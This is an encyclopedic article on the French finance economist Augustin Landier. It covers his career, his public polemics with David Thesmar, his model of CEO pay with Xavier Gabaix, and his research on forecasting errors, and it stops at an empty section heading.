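# Augustin Landier: finance economist and voice in French economic debate

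## Education, academic posts and part in French economic debate

Augustin Landier, born in 1974, is a French economist and professor of finance at HEC Paris, a business school. Economists know him mainly for a model of chief executives' pay he developed with Xavier Gabaix and for studies of how investors forecast profits. Since the mid-2000s, he and David Thesmar, also a finance professor, have argued in columns for the French business press and in short books that the French are too suspicious of markets and too trusting of the state.

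### Universities and investment firms

Landier came to economics from mathematics. He entered the École normale supérieure in Paris, which trains many of France's academics, through its mathematics competition and studied there from 1994 to 1998. According to his CV, he passed the agrégation in mathematics (a competitive examination for teachers) in 1995 and earned postgraduate diplomas in philosophy of science in 1996 and economics in 1998. He completed a doctorate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2002. Several of his early working papers are about how entrepreneurs finance start-ups and the stigma they carry if the start-ups fail.

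He taught finance at the University of Chicago from 2002 to 2004 and at New York University's Stern School of Business from 2004 to 2009. HEC Paris's French-language page, *Augustin Landier*, lists 2004–2009 for both posts, evidently by mistake. He spent March to September 2009 at the International Monetary Fund, where he and Kenichi Ueda wrote a paper on restructuring failing banks. That September he became a professor at the Toulouse School of Economics. He moved to HEC Paris in 2017, according to the school's English page, *Augustin Landier*, though some biographies still place him in Toulouse.

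From March 2007 to June 2008, while still on the Stern faculty, Landier was also a director and portfolio manager at Old Lane, a New York hedge fund business owned by Citigroup. He built quantitative long-short strategies there, which use statistical rules to choose some shares to buy and others to bet against. In July 2008 he became a founding partner of Ada Investment Management, which offered socially responsible investment products. According to Zonebourse's *Augustin Landier*, his co-founder was Vinay Nair. The two published a book on responsible investing that November, and Landier left the firm in January 2009.

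He later did research for CFM, a Paris hedge fund manager, and for AXA IM Chorus, a quantitative fund manager within the insurer AXA's investment arm. In 2017, a conference biography from Les Rencontres Économiques described him as head of the Chorus research lab.

His main official role was on the Conseil d'analyse économique (CAE), the council of economists that advises the French prime minister. He joined in September 2010 and, according to HEC's English page, served two terms, 2010–12 and 2014–16. For the council he wrote about consumer protection (with Gabaix and Thesmar), credit for small firms, venture capital (with Jean Tirole and Marie Ekeland) and the digital economy.

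In 2014 Landier won the prize for the best young economist in France. The jury chose him from 34 applicants. The newspaper Le Monde and the Cercle des économistes, an association of economists, have awarded the prize since 2000 to a French economist under forty for scholarship and contribution to public debate. Thesmar had won it in 2007 and Gabaix in 2011. In its announcement, the Cercle called Landier's work "often controversial, sometimes polemic within the Cercle itself but always well documented and rigorous".

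### Fixed-term contracts and young workers

Landier wrote his first widely cited paper, *The Perverse Effects of Partial Labour Market Reform* (2002), with Olivier Blanchard, then at MIT. French law makes permanent employees costly to dismiss. Governments left this protection largely in place but made it easier to hire new workers on fixed-term contracts, which expire without a dismissal. Blanchard and Landier asked whether this kind of reform helps the people it is meant for.

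They reason that an employer cannot tell in advance how good a new recruit will be. It hires someone into an entry-level job, observes their work, and then decides whether to keep them in a permanent post, which will be expensive to end, or let them go and try somebody else. Fixed-term contracts make it cheaper to let workers go after the trial, so firms hire more readily. But ending a permanent post costs as much as before, so the gap between the two costs widens and firms set a higher bar for keeping anyone. Some workers who would have been kept under the old rules now go back to looking for work.

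More hiring lowers unemployment and more separations raise it, so the total can rise. Blanchard and Landier point out that even if unemployment falls, workers may be worse off, because they go through many short jobs and spells of unemployment before reaching a regular job. The harm comes from the reform being partial, since cutting dismissal costs for all contracts would not open the same gap between them.

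They then looked at French data on young workers since the early 1980s and concluded that the reforms had substantially increased turnover without much reducing the time people spent unemployed. This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from one country over two decades in which much else changed, so the claim about causes depends heavily on the model.

### The partnership with David Thesmar

Thesmar studied at the École Polytechnique and taught at HEC from 2005 to 2016 before leaving for MIT's Sloan School of Management, according to Polytechnique Insights' *David Thesmar*. Landier arrived at HEC the year after Thesmar left. The two have collaborated on most kinds of work. Their journal articles are technical finance. One found that entrepreneurs with overly optimistic forecasts tend to borrow short-term, and another dealt with companies that apply a single discount rate to projects of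 differing risk. They write books and columns for general readers. The columns have appeared mainly in the business daily Les Echos and later also in the weekly L'Express. The earliest L'Express piece on Landier's website dates from February 2016.

The columns are quick and opinionated, and not all of them have aged well. On 27 July 2007 the pair published "Le megakrach n'aura pas lieu" ("The mega-crash will not happen"). Two weeks later BNP Paribas froze three funds exposed to American mortgages, and the financial crisis was under way. "Vive la finance !" appeared on 2 October 2008, less than three weeks after Lehman Brothers failed. But from 2008 the pair also asked for much fuller disclosure by financial firms, and by September 2011 they were calling in Le Monde for French banks to be recapitalised, so it would be wrong to see them as spokesmen for the banks.

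They have also done paid work together. Landier's site lists a report on the economic impact of France's fourth mobile phone licence, which Iliad, the licence holder, commissioned. The report came before their better-known study for Uber.

### French distrust of markets

*Le Grand Méchant Marché* ("The Big Bad Market", 2007) was the first of the French books. Its subtitle describes French fear of the market as a *fantasme*, a fantasy to decode. Introducing the book at a debate with Landier and Thesmar, the host said they argued that a more developed financial system speeds up growth and attacked the commonplaces of French anti-capitalism. The debate is recorded in *Révolution des données* (2011), from the Institut de l'entreprise, a business think tank. The book won the Rossi Prize of the Académie des sciences morales et politiques and a prize from the Manpower institute.

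*Investigating capitalism aversion* (Landier, Thesmar and Thoenig, 2008), a research paper related to the book, uses three questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries the same questions since the early 1980s. The three questions are whether owners alone should run a business or appoint its managers, whether competition is good, and whether private ownership of industry should grow. The percentages in favour in some of the 18 richest countries in the sample are listed below, in order of support for competition.

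| Country | Owners should control the firm | Competition is good | More private ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.7 | 62.8 | 86.3 |
| Sweden | 32.5 | 60.1 | 76.5 |
| Germany | 36.5 | 58.1 | 77.8 |
| United Kingdom | 46.0 | 47.3 | 67.2 |
| France | 22.0 | 40.5 | 80.8 |
| Japan | 40.4 | 34.2 | 70.3 |
| Netherlands | 33.6 | 33.1 | 78.5 |

France ranks last of the 18 countries on the first question, ten points below Sweden. It ranks low on competition, but above Japan and the Netherlands. The French favour private ownership more than the British or the Germans do. Their answers mainly show an objection to shareholders having the only say in who runs a company, so "aversion to capitalism" describes them only loosely.

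Landier and his colleagues compare two explanations for people's views of markets. Under the self-interest hypothesis, people oppose markets when markets threaten their income. Under the slow-learning hypothesis, people sincerely disagree about which system works best, and they revise their views slowly, mostly from what happens in their own country. A government can compensate people who stand to lose from a reform, but compensation does little to persuade those who believe the reform will damage the country. The researchers recommend offering that second group explanation and credible evidence from abroad.

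Comparing national averages would not separate the two, because opinions shape institutions as well as the other way round. The authors instead estimated an equation of this form for individuals:

attitude = country effect + year effect + β × (personal trait × national institution) + γ × (other personal traits) + error

The coefficient β measures whether a trait such as age matters more in countries with a certain institution. The country effect accounts for anything that makes a whole country more or less friendly to markets.

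To test for self-interest, they needed data on people's financial wealth, which the survey does not record, so they used pensions as a stand-in. People near retirement own far more financial assets than the young where workers save for their own retirement, but only slightly more where current contributions pay for pensions. If self-interest shapes opinions, older people should be more pro-market than younger people mainly in countries where workers save for their own retirement. The results fit this pattern, but the effect was small. When pension savings are larger by 10% of national income, the difference in support for private ownership between 50-year-olds and 30-year-olds grows by 0.6 percentage points, against average support of 63%.

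They used the collapse of communism to test for slow learning. Outside the former socialist countries, people born after 1970 were about three points less likely than their elders to favour private ownership. In the former socialist countries, older people, who had grown up under planning, were more sceptical of markets than the young. They also found that a burst of growth strengthens pro-market opinion in countries that already have pro-market institutions, as if people credited whatever system they live under. Religion and the origin of a country's legal system accounted for more than 40% of the variation between countries.

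The post-communist comparison is the best evidence in the paper, because people's survey answers could not have caused the event it relies on. The figure for religion and law is a correlation across countries, so it is weak evidence of how the beliefs arose. The word "learning" also presupposes a right answer that favours markets. A French respondent who wants employees to help choose the managers may have a different view of who a company is for, and growth statistics cannot show whether that view is right.

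Landier and colleagues found no correlation between pro-market opinions and how far people trust one another, but other economists reached a different result. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer present a model in which people who expect to live among uncivil people demand regulation and do not invest in social capital, and so help to produce the society they feared. They also tested this on the World Values Survey and found that distrust is associated with demand for state control. If they are right, the French are wary of markets less because they are poorly informed about economics than because they have low expectations of other people.

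Landier and Thesmar also differed in tone from *Nos phobies économiques*, a book reviewed by La Vie des idées (2011) that covers eight economic fears of the French, including finance, unemployment and immigration. The book treats these fears as more than fantasies and worth taking seriously. It is modest about solutions, while Landier and Thesmar were seldom seen as modest about theirs.

### Opening up the state's data

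*La Société translucide* ("The Translucent Society", 2010) turned from the market to the state. After the crisis, many people in France wanted the government to take back control of the economy. Landier and Thesmar replied that the state is not benevolent by nature, and asked who would regulate the regulator. At the 2011 debate, Landier described several ways regulation goes wrong. He said that a financial regulator often depends on banks to understand what the banks are doing, and comes to think like them, even without corruption. He added that politicians work to shorter deadlines than shareholders, and that committees of independent experts lack a devil's advocate, so discussion strengthens what the majority already believed.

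He illustrated the overconfidence of experts with an experiment that he credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A rat chooses between two branches of a tunnel, and the sweet is on the left two times out of three. Rats soon go left every time. Mathematicians given a similar task refuse to accept being wrong a third of the time and keep looking for a pattern. The rats do better because always choosing left succeeds six times out of nine, while choosing left at random two thirds of the time succeeds only five times out of nine.

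The book proposes publishing detailed data so that outsiders can check policy. Landier's best example was the backdating of stock options in the United States. Researchers using public records noticed that companies always seemed to grant options to their bosses when the share price was at a low. The same bosses also seemed to foresee the movements of the whole stock market, and the only explanation left was that they had picked the dates afterwards. In France the authors wanted similar scrutiny of the research tax credit and of the health insurer's records on medicines. Thesmar suggested something like a merger of the national audit court with INSEE, the statistics office, because the auditors thought like accountants and few had statistical training.

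The host of the debate raised worries about privacy and about overwhelming the public with figures. Landier answered that the state can anonymise data and delay its release. Thesmar thought the complaint about too much information was one that technocrats like to make and was at odds with democracy.

Alexandre Pebereau, an executive at France Télécom Orange, raised a more awkward objection. He said that France had published more about pensions than about almost anything else and that most experts agreed the system needed reform, yet most of the public opposed reform. He added that before the American mortgage crisis, the public database had covered no housing slump, so home loans looked like the safest of assets. Landier replied that data need trustworthy intermediaries, such as data journalists, to turn them into dashboards people can use. That might help with a truncated database, but it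 does much less for pensions, where the figures were available and people were unmoved, much as his own 2008 paper would lead one to expect. Thesmar had conceded earlier that the book rests on an act of faith that politicians have to act on a truth once it is beyond dispute.

Both HEC and the Institut de l'entreprise say the book won the Turgot Prize for economics writing, but Landier's CV from that time lists only a nomination.

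### Against nostalgia for industry

The third book, *10 idées qui coulent la France* ("Ten ideas that are sinking France"; Landier and Thesmar, 2013), is a short polemic against clichés. Landier's own list and one catalogue entry date it to 2014, but the university record gives November 2013, and his press campaign on its main theme began that September. The clichés include the notions that markets are a dictatorship of the short term and that more Europe will solve the crisis. The one that drew the most attention was "to save jobs, we must save industry".

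In *Les champions nationaux contre la croissance*, a column for Les Echos, Landier and Thesmar (2006) argued that state support for big established companies holds back the firms that would replace them. Following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, they wrote that new firms produce most growth. A protected champion absorbs private capital and skilled workers that younger companies need, and its protection deters challengers. As evidence, they said that all of France's 25 largest companies already existed in 1960, compared with only six of the 25 largest in the United States. The American figure looks too low, since Exxon, General Electric, IBM, Procter & Gamble, General Motors, Ford and others are older than that. They may have meant companies that were already among the largest in 1960.

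In interviews in autumn 2013, Landier argued that all the jobs France had created since the 1980s were in services, that bringing factories back would create few more, and that French industry was threatened more by its own failings than by globalisation. On 12 September, the day President François Hollande presented 34 plans for a "new industrial France", Landier appeared on the radio station France Inter with Fleur Pellerin, one of Hollande's ministers.

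The book's main opponent was in effect Hollande's government, whose industry minister, Arnaud Montebourg, championed "economic patriotism". The case for the government's side rests on trade as well as jobs, because manufacturing supplies most of France's exports. Landier and Thesmar had themselves opened the 2006 column with the return of the trade deficit as a sign of decline. Counting where new jobs appear does not address that concern. Their earlier argument about young firms comes closer, because it leaves room for new industrial companies and objects only to propping up old ones.

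## Why chief executives' pay rose: the model with Xavier Gabaix

Between 1980 and 2003, the pay of chief executives at large American companies rose about sixfold after inflation, while the American economy doubled in size. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Gabaix and Landier noted that the total market value of the 500 largest companies' shares and debt had also risen sixfold. They argued that competition for managers would make pay rise by the same factor. Both men were then teaching at New York University.

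Economists already had several explanations for the rise in chief executives' pay. Some said that stock options expose managers to risk, so managers want more money. Others said that managers could now move more easily between companies, or that boards had become too weak to bargain with them. Gabaix and Landier thought all of these had some merit, but nobody could say how much of the rise each one explained. They wanted a model simple enough to calibrate with data.

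### Matching managers to companies

Gabaix and Landier used an assignment model, in which competition matches people of different talent to jobs of different size, and this matching sets their pay. Sherwin Rosen had explained the incomes of superstars in a similar way in 1981, and Marko Terviö had applied an assignment model to chief executives in 2003.

In the model, a manager of talent T adds C × S^γ × T to the value of a company of size S. C measures how much talent matters, and γ measures how its effect grows with company size. If γ is 1, a better manager adds the same percentage to the value of any company. A candidate who would add 0.01% more than another is then worth an extra $10 million to a company valued at $100 billion and an extra $1 million to a company valued at $10 billion, so the larger company outbids the smaller one. The best manager ends up at the largest company, the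 second best at the second largest, and so on.

Each company must also have no reason to replace its manager with the next one up the ranking, so the extra pay must be at least as much as the extra value that manager would add. The step in pay between ranks therefore equals the small difference in talent multiplied by what talent is worth to the company at that rank. A top manager's pay is the sum of all the steps below, so it depends on what many other companies would bid.

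To add up the steps, Gabaix and Landier needed to know how company size and talent change with rank. Size is easy to observe. The company ranked n has a size of roughly A/n^α, where A is a constant and α is close to 1, so the 100th largest is about a tenth the size of the 10th. Talent is harder, because nobody can measure it directly. Here they borrowed from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the highest values in a large sample. For almost any standard distribution of talent, the gap between neighbours near the top is approximately B × n^(β−1), where B and β are constants. They could then solve for pay without knowing which distribution was the right one:

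pay = D × R^(β/α) × S^(γ − β/α)

S is the size of the manager's own company. R is the size of a reference company, for which Gabaix and Landier chose the 250th largest. D is the same for all companies and reflects how much talent matters and how much the top managers differ in talent.

Gabaix and Landier set α and γ at 1 and β at 2/3. With those values, adding up the steps makes pay proportional to A × n^(−1/3), which equals A^(2/3) × S^(1/3) because n equals A/S. Since A is 250 times R, pay is proportional to R^(2/3) × S^(1/3).

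Gabaix and Landier chose β to produce the exponent of one third because economists had known since the 1950s that, among companies in the same year, pay rises much more slowly than company size. The model's testable prediction is about growth over time. The two exponents add up to γ, so if γ is 1 and all companies grow together, pay must grow in proportion to their size.

### What happens when companies double in size

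In their calibration for 2004, the reference company was worth $25 billion and its chief executive earned $8.34 million, both in dollars of the year 2000. The equation then gives these results for a manager's job at that company:

| Change | Pay is multiplied by | New pay |
|---|---|---|
| This company doubles, the others stay the same | 2^(1/3) = 1.26 | $10.5 million |
| The others double, this company stays the same | 2^(2/3) = 1.59 | $13.2 million |
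| All companies double | 2 | $16.7 million |

If one company doubles in size while the others stay the same, it moves up the size ranking and hires a better manager away from another company, paying 26% more than before. If all companies double, the ranking doesn't change and each keeps its manager. But talent is now worth twice as much to every company, so pay rises until none would gain by hiring another's manager. If all the others double and one company doesn't, it falls in the ranking and hires a less able manager, but still pays 59% more than before.

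The same arithmetic explains why a sixfold rise in company values could raise pay sixfold. Anyone who extrapolated from differences between companies in a single year would have expected pay to rise by a factor of only 1.8, the cube root of six.

In the model, the market pays managers for their talent. A takeover does not make them more talented, so the equation gives them no reason to make their companies bigger through acquisitions. The equation also holds when share prices are wrong, because shareholders who overvalue companies will overvalue the people who run them by the same factor.

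### Small differences in talent, large differences in pay

Gabaix and Landier then estimated that if the 250th-largest company could have the country's best chief executive for a year at no extra salary, its value would rise by 0.016%, or about $4 million. Yet the best chief executive earns about $53 million on the figures above, 530% more than the 250th. The 250th company will not pay an extra $44 million to gain $4 million, but the largest company will pay it because it has far more value at stake.

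Gabaix and Landier wrote that chief executives are "no supermen or women", only slightly more talented people managing huge stakes. A rougher argument reaches a similar conclusion with much less mathematics. If a manager who cost $25 million more could raise the value of a $25 billion company by over 0.1%, the company would hire that manager. It does not, so the gain must be smaller.

Both arguments estimate talent from pay rather than from what managers do. They assume that companies pay managers what they are worth to them, so if boards overpay, salaries are little evidence of talent. The 530% figure also depends on company sizes following the power law exactly, up to the largest company. That company would then be worth over $6 trillion, far more than any American company at the time, so the gap the model supports in practice is smaller.

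### How the predictions fared

The main test used the 1,000 largest American companies from 1992 to 2004. Gabaix and Landier estimated how pay varied with the company's own size and with the size of the 250th-largest company in the previous year. They found exponents of 0.37 and 0.72, close to the predicted 0.33 and 0.67. They could not reject a sum of exactly one at the usual 5% level in any version of the test. The fit is good, but the second exponent rests on only about a dozen different values, because the 250th-largest company has one size each year.

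For the longer period from 1970, they had to rely on two imperfect indices of executive pay. Comparing the start and end of the period gave a γ of 1.17 with one index and 0.85 with the other.

They also compared 17 countries using a survey by the pay consultants Towers Perrin. The size of a country's typical large company explained about half the variation in pay for running a company of fixed size. The estimated exponent was 0.38, while the model predicts 0.67, and they described the data as poorer than what academics normally use. Japan did not fit the model. The value of its companies soared in the 1980s without a comparable rise in pay, perhaps because Japanese boards tend to promote from within, so companies hardly compete for each other's managers.

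### Do managers set their own pay?

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried offer the main rival explanation. They argue that managers have captured the boards that should bargain with them, and take as much pay as they can without provoking outrage. In their view, stock options help managers do this because they pass for incentives while raising total pay. Gabaix and Landier call this the "skimming" view.

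Gabaix and Landier argued that if skimming explained the whole rise since 1980, the average chief executive would be stealing about 80% of his or her pay, which they found implausible. They also compared companies using an index of shareholder rights and takeover defences. A company two standard deviations worse on the index paid its chief executive only about 11% more, and they found no sign that badly governed companies raised pay more after a strong year on the stock market. Finally, pay does not double when company size doubles, as it would if managers simply skimmed a fixed share of cash flow.

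The first reply rebuts only the claim that skimming explains the whole rise in pay. Gabaix and Landier acknowledged that the index used in the governance comparison is crude and so probably understates the effect. Their analysis of contagion suggests a bigger problem. In the model, if a tenth of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of the same size, pay doubles everywhere, because the other companies have to compete for the same managers. (If a tenth decide to pay half as much, pay falls by only 9%.) A few captured boards could therefore push up pay at well-governed companies too, and a comparison between good and bad boards would miss most of their effect.

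Gabaix and Landier accepted that a mixed explanation was "very defensible". Company earnings rose only about two and a half times between 1980 and 2003, much less than market values. If earnings are the right measure of company size, growth explains about half the change in pay, and contagion from overpaying companies, which nobody had measured, might explain the rest.

### The decades when pay stood still

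The historical data are harder to reconcile with the model. Frydman and Saks (2010), in *Executive Compensation*, collected the pay of the three best-paid officers at 101 large American companies from 1936 to 2005, much of it by hand from company filings. Median pay was $0.74 million in 1950 and $0.82 million in 1970, in 2000 dollars, although companies grew considerably over those twenty years. Between 1980 and 2000, median pay rose by a factor of 4.4.

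Pensions and perks, which are missing from the data, cannot plausibly explain the gap. Frydman and Saks calculated that for pay to have grown as fast earlier as it did after 1980, hidden benefits would have had to reach $2.4 million per executive in 1970, almost three times the total pay they could observe. They also warned that pay and company size may appear closely linked in recent decades only because both happened to rise.

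In an earlier version of the study, Frydman and Saks (2007) found that larger companies paid more than smaller ones by a similar margin throughout the century, and that only the link between company size and pay over time changed. The theory's account of how managers are sorted by company size therefore looks fairly secure, but its explanation of the sixfold rise in pay is in doubt.

Gabaix and Landier knew of these findings from an earlier draft and called the flat decades a puzzle. Taken at face value, the findings imply a γ of about zero before 1970. Gabaix and Landier suggested that more people may have acquired the skills to run a company, that unions or social norms may have held pay down, or that companies may have promoted from within, as in Japan. Frydman and Molloy (2012) later found some support for the second explanation in the 1940s. In *Pay Cuts for the Boss*, they reported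 that stronger unions contributed greatly to the fall in executives' pay relative to other workers' between 1940 and 1946, while salary controls and taxes had a modest effect at best. But if the model needs a different additional cause for each period, it explains less than it first appeared to.

The skimming view explains this evidence no better. Boards and shareholders were, if anything, weaker in the 1950s and 1960s than later, so managers who could set their own pay should have been well paid then. Frydman and Saks concluded that no single theory was likely to explain the whole record.

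### The financial crisis as a test

The 2008 crisis let economists test whether pay also falls when company values fall. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size* (2014), Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat extended the data to 2011 and compared the 500 largest companies before and after the crash. They valued shares and options on the date companies granted them, so the pay figures exclude later gains or losses.

| Period | Total firm value | Value of shares alone | Chief executives' pay |
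|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | −17% | −38% | −28% |
| 2009–2011 | +19% | +27% | +22% |

Pay moved in the direction the model predicts both times. In the crash it fell much more than total firm value, Gabaix and Landier's preferred measure of size, but less than share values. From 1980 to 2011, firm value rose by 425%, while one pay index rose by 569% and the other by 341%.

Some of the link could be mechanical, because a board that grants the same number of options every year automatically pays more when the share price rises. Gabaix and colleagues removed the roughly 9% of cases that fit this pattern, and the results barely changed. The crisis is less useful for distinguishing between theories, because managers who fear outrage would also take less in a slump. Gabaix and colleagues answered that the skimming view does not predict how much less, whereas their own prediction is precise enough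 for data to disprove.

By that standard, the new estimates are mixed. Over 1992–2011, only three of the six main versions of the test were clearly consistent with exponents that add up to one. In the other three the sum was higher, reaching 1.19. When they measured size by share value alone, all six sums fell below one, between 0.81 and 0.92. The results for year-to-year changes also depended on how size was measured. A 1% rise in total firm value went with a rise in pay of 1.01% or 0.82%, depending on the index, but a 1% rise in share value went with only 0.64% or 0.41%. Pay may respond with a delay, as they suggested. The estimates support a broad tendency for pay and company values to move together since about 1970, but they do not establish the one-for-one rule.

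In *Risk and the CEO Market*, Edmans and Gabaix later extended the model to managers who dislike risk. Riskier companies then hire less talented managers and pay them more, so the largest company no longer necessarily gets the most talented manager.

### How much pay should depend on performance

The 2008 model explains how much chief executives earn but not why so much of their pay comes in shares and options. Edmans, Gabaix and Landier took up that question in *A Multiplicative Model of Optimal CEO Incentives in Market Equilibrium* (2009). In 1990 Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy had found that a chief executive lost only $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders lost. This seemed far too little to make anyone work hard, and the figure was even lower at the largest companies.

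Edmans and colleagues argued that percentages matter more than dollars. Suppose a manager can slack off, or choose a pet project over a better one, which lowers the company's value by a fraction e but pleases the manager as much as a pay rise of Λ × e, where Λ is a constant. A manager with annual pay w and shares worth V gains Λ × e × w and loses e × V, so the manager will do the right thing as long as V is at least Λ × w. Shares should therefore make up at least a fixed fraction of pay, whatever the size of the company.

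The share of the company that the manager needs to own is V divided by S, or Λ × w/S. Pay rises with the cube root of company size, so a company eight times as large pays its manager twice as much, and the manager needs to own a quarter of the percentage stake. In general, the stake should be proportional to company size raised to the power −2/3. Among the 500 largest American companies from 1992 to 2006, the measured exponent was −0.61, statistically indistinguishable from the prediction. Under these assumptions, a sensible contract would give managers of giant companies a small stake, which critics had read as a sign of weak boards.

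The absolute level of incentives is harder to judge, because the theory does not predict the value of Λ. In 1999, a 1% rise in company value typically increased a chief executive's wealth by about 9% of annual pay. If serious misbehaviour reduces a company's value by a tenth, as Edmans and colleagues assumed, these incentives deter it when it is worth less to the manager than about 0.9 times annual pay. That is enough to deter many kinds of misbehaviour, but probably not staying on for years after one should have left.

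Owning shares also doesn't deter chief executives from small luxuries. If the chief executive of a $20 billion company buys an unnecessary $20 million jet, the share price should fall by 0.1%. A chief executive with $50 million in shares loses $50,000 but has the use of the jet. More shares would not solve this, so the board has to watch such spending directly.

In this model, the market for talent alone determines total pay, and the need for incentives affects only how companies divide it between cash and shares. This separation depends on the assumption that managers are indifferent to risk. Edmans and colleagues also accepted that rent extraction, Bebchuk and Fried's explanation for high pay, may lie behind generous hidden pensions, pay that rewards managers for a rising stock market, and cases in which a company's shares go up when its chief executive dies.

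## Forecasting errors and the price of moral choices: research with David Thesmar

Much of Landier's research with David Thesmar studies people who are less calculating than the companies in his pay model, which work out what a manager is worth to them and bid accordingly. Some of that research measures the mistakes people make in forecasting, and some measures how much money they will give up for their moral beliefs.

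### Slow forecasts and cheap shares

Shares in very profitable companies have tended to earn more than their risk seems to justify, a pattern finance economists call the profitability anomaly. It is puzzling because profits are public, so investors should bid up the shares until the extra return disappears. In *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*, Bouchaud, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued that investors update their forecasts too slowly. Landier and Thesmar began the work while doing research at the hedge fund manager CFM, and the Journal of Finance published it in 2019.

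They assumed that forecasters follow this rule:

new forecast = (1 − λ) × rational forecast + λ × previous forecast

The rational forecast uses all available information, and λ measures how sticky expectations are. A forecaster takes in all the news at once if λ is zero and overreacts if it is negative. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko had earlier used the same rule to study inflation forecasts.

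Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $10 a share every year, and news arrives that justifies a forecast of $12. With a λ of 0.16, the new forecast is 0.84 × 12 + 0.16 × 10, or $11.68. A year later, with no further news, it rises to $11.95. If investors pay 15 times forecast earnings, the share first trades at about $175 instead of $180. Anyone who buys at that price gains about $4 over the next year as the forecast rises.

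Companies with high profits are more likely than others to have had good news recently, so on average their share prices have further to rise. This happens only if profits persist. When this year's profit is a poor guide to next year's, ignoring it makes a forecast only slightly less accurate.

Nobody can observe the rational forecast, but economists can estimate λ without it. In the example, analysts raised their forecast by $1.68 and were still $0.32 too low. The error divided by the revision is 0.19, which equals λ/(1 − λ). If analysts are sticky, companies whose forecasts have just gone up should beat those forecasts.

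Bouchaud and colleagues found this pattern in analysts' forecasts of annual earnings per share from 1989 to 2015 and estimated λ at 0.14. When they estimated λ separately for 6,938 analysts, the average was 0.16, although more than a quarter overreacted. A second method, based on whether one revision tends to follow another in the same direction, gave a lower and less precise estimate of 0.06. Analysts who covered more industries had stickier forecasts, perhaps because they had less attention to give each one.

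The researchers then sorted stocks into three groups by the stickiness of the forecasts for each company. Within each group, they calculated the return from buying the most profitable fifth of stocks and betting against the least profitable fifth. Adjusted for standard measures of risk, this strategy earned 1.02% a month in the stickiest group and 0.51% in the least sticky. This is the paper's strongest evidence because it links stock returns to forecasting errors that the researchers had measured separately. It also supports their assumption that investors think much as analysts do.

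However, they had only about ten annual observations for a typical company, and they used all of them, including those from after the trades, so nobody could have followed this strategy at the time. To check whether hindsight had produced the result, they simulated 10,000 markets in which everyone forecast rationally, and found that hindsight tended to produce the opposite pattern. The noise in such short records is harder to deal with. The strategy also earned half a percent a month even where analysts seemed, on the whole, to overreact, so slow forecasts may be only part of the explanation.

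### Overreaction to the latest number

Landier and Thesmar then worked on an experiment that gave nearly the opposite result. Economists who study real analysts do not know what information each forecaster had or what process generates the profits. *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) controlled both by asking people to forecast computer-generated numbers. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the study in 2023.

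The computer generated each series with the equation:

next value = ρ × latest value + random noise

The number ρ is the persistence of the series. At 0, the latest value does not help predict the next one. At 1, the series has no tendency to return to any level, and in between it drifts back towards an average of zero. The researchers recruited 207 people online and randomly assigned each to one of six levels of persistence. Participants saw 40 past values, then spent 40 rounds forecasting the next two values, and earned more for accurate forecasts.

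The best forecast of the next value is the latest value times ρ, the persistence of the series. Afrouzi and colleagues measured how much people's forecasts moved with the latest value, which let them calculate the persistence those forecasts implied.

| True persistence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence implied by forecasts | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

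People overreacted most to the latest value when the series had little persistence. If a series had no persistence and its latest value was 40, the best forecast was 0, but the typical forecast was about 18. Ignorance of statistics does not seem to be the cause. The researchers repeated the task with 204 MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science and told half of them the form of the equation. That half made much the same errors as the others.

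Existing theories fitted these results badly. Rules that project recent values forward produce too much overreaction when persistence is low. "Diagnostic expectations", a leading theory in which people exaggerate the importance of news, implies no overreaction when persistence is zero.

Afrouzi and colleagues suggested that people misjudge the long-run average of the series because the latest value comes to mind easily, while using older values takes effort. Their estimate of the average therefore leans towards the latest value. A sensible forecast is ρ times the latest value plus (1 − ρ) times the average, so if the estimated average moves by a fraction k of the latest value, the implied persistence is ρ + (1 − ρ) × k. When ρ is 0, a k of 0.45 gives the figure in the table. When ρ is 1, the average drops out of the formula, so misjudging it causes no bias.

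The average also matters more for distant forecasts. When ρ is 0.8, its weight is 0.2 in a forecast one step ahead and 0.67 in one five steps ahead, so overreaction should grow with distance. Further experiments showed that it does, and this is one of the three main findings of Afrouzi and colleagues (2023).

They tested the explanation more directly by trying to draw people's attention away from the latest value. Some participants saw a red line at zero, the true average. Others had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before each forecast. Each change removed about two thirds of the overreaction in forecasts one step ahead, though clicking had a weaker effect on forecasts two steps ahead. Clicking is the better test because it gives people no new information, whereas the red line shows them the average, which would help under almost any theory.

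Participants could see the earlier values on the screen but had difficulty using them. Afrouzi and colleagues present memory as only one possible reason for this difficulty, though economists often describe the theory as one of memory.

### How forecasts can be both too slow and too fast

One difference between the two studies is how far ahead people were forecasting. Bouchaud and colleagues studied forecasts for the next year or two and noted that other economists had found overreaction in analysts' forecasts of long-term growth. Time since the news may matter too. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that forecasts of unemployment and inflation react too little at first and overshoot later.

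Participants in the experiment also saw one clean series, whereas analysts piece together a company's prospects from noisy signals. Afrouzi and colleagues showed that adding noise to their model can produce underreaction, and that overreaction should still be relatively stronger for less persistent series. They found this pattern in sales forecasts, where analysts underreacted for most companies, but less so for those whose sales growth was less persistent.

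The same person can make both errors. In Afrouzi and colleagues' experimental data, participants overreacted to the latest number but also anchored on their own previous forecasts. When the researchers fitted the sticky rule to these data, the weight on previous forecasts was 0.14, the same as the main estimate for analysts.

The theory only partly reconciles the two studies. The typical company in the analyst study had a cash-flow persistence of only 0.22, a level at which people in the experiment overreacted strongly, so something else must have dampened the analysts' reactions. Noise in their information is the obvious candidate, but neither study measured it. The theory therefore explains where overreaction should be relatively strong, but it cannot yet predict whether forecasters in a new market will underreact or overreact.

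### An auction for ethical shares

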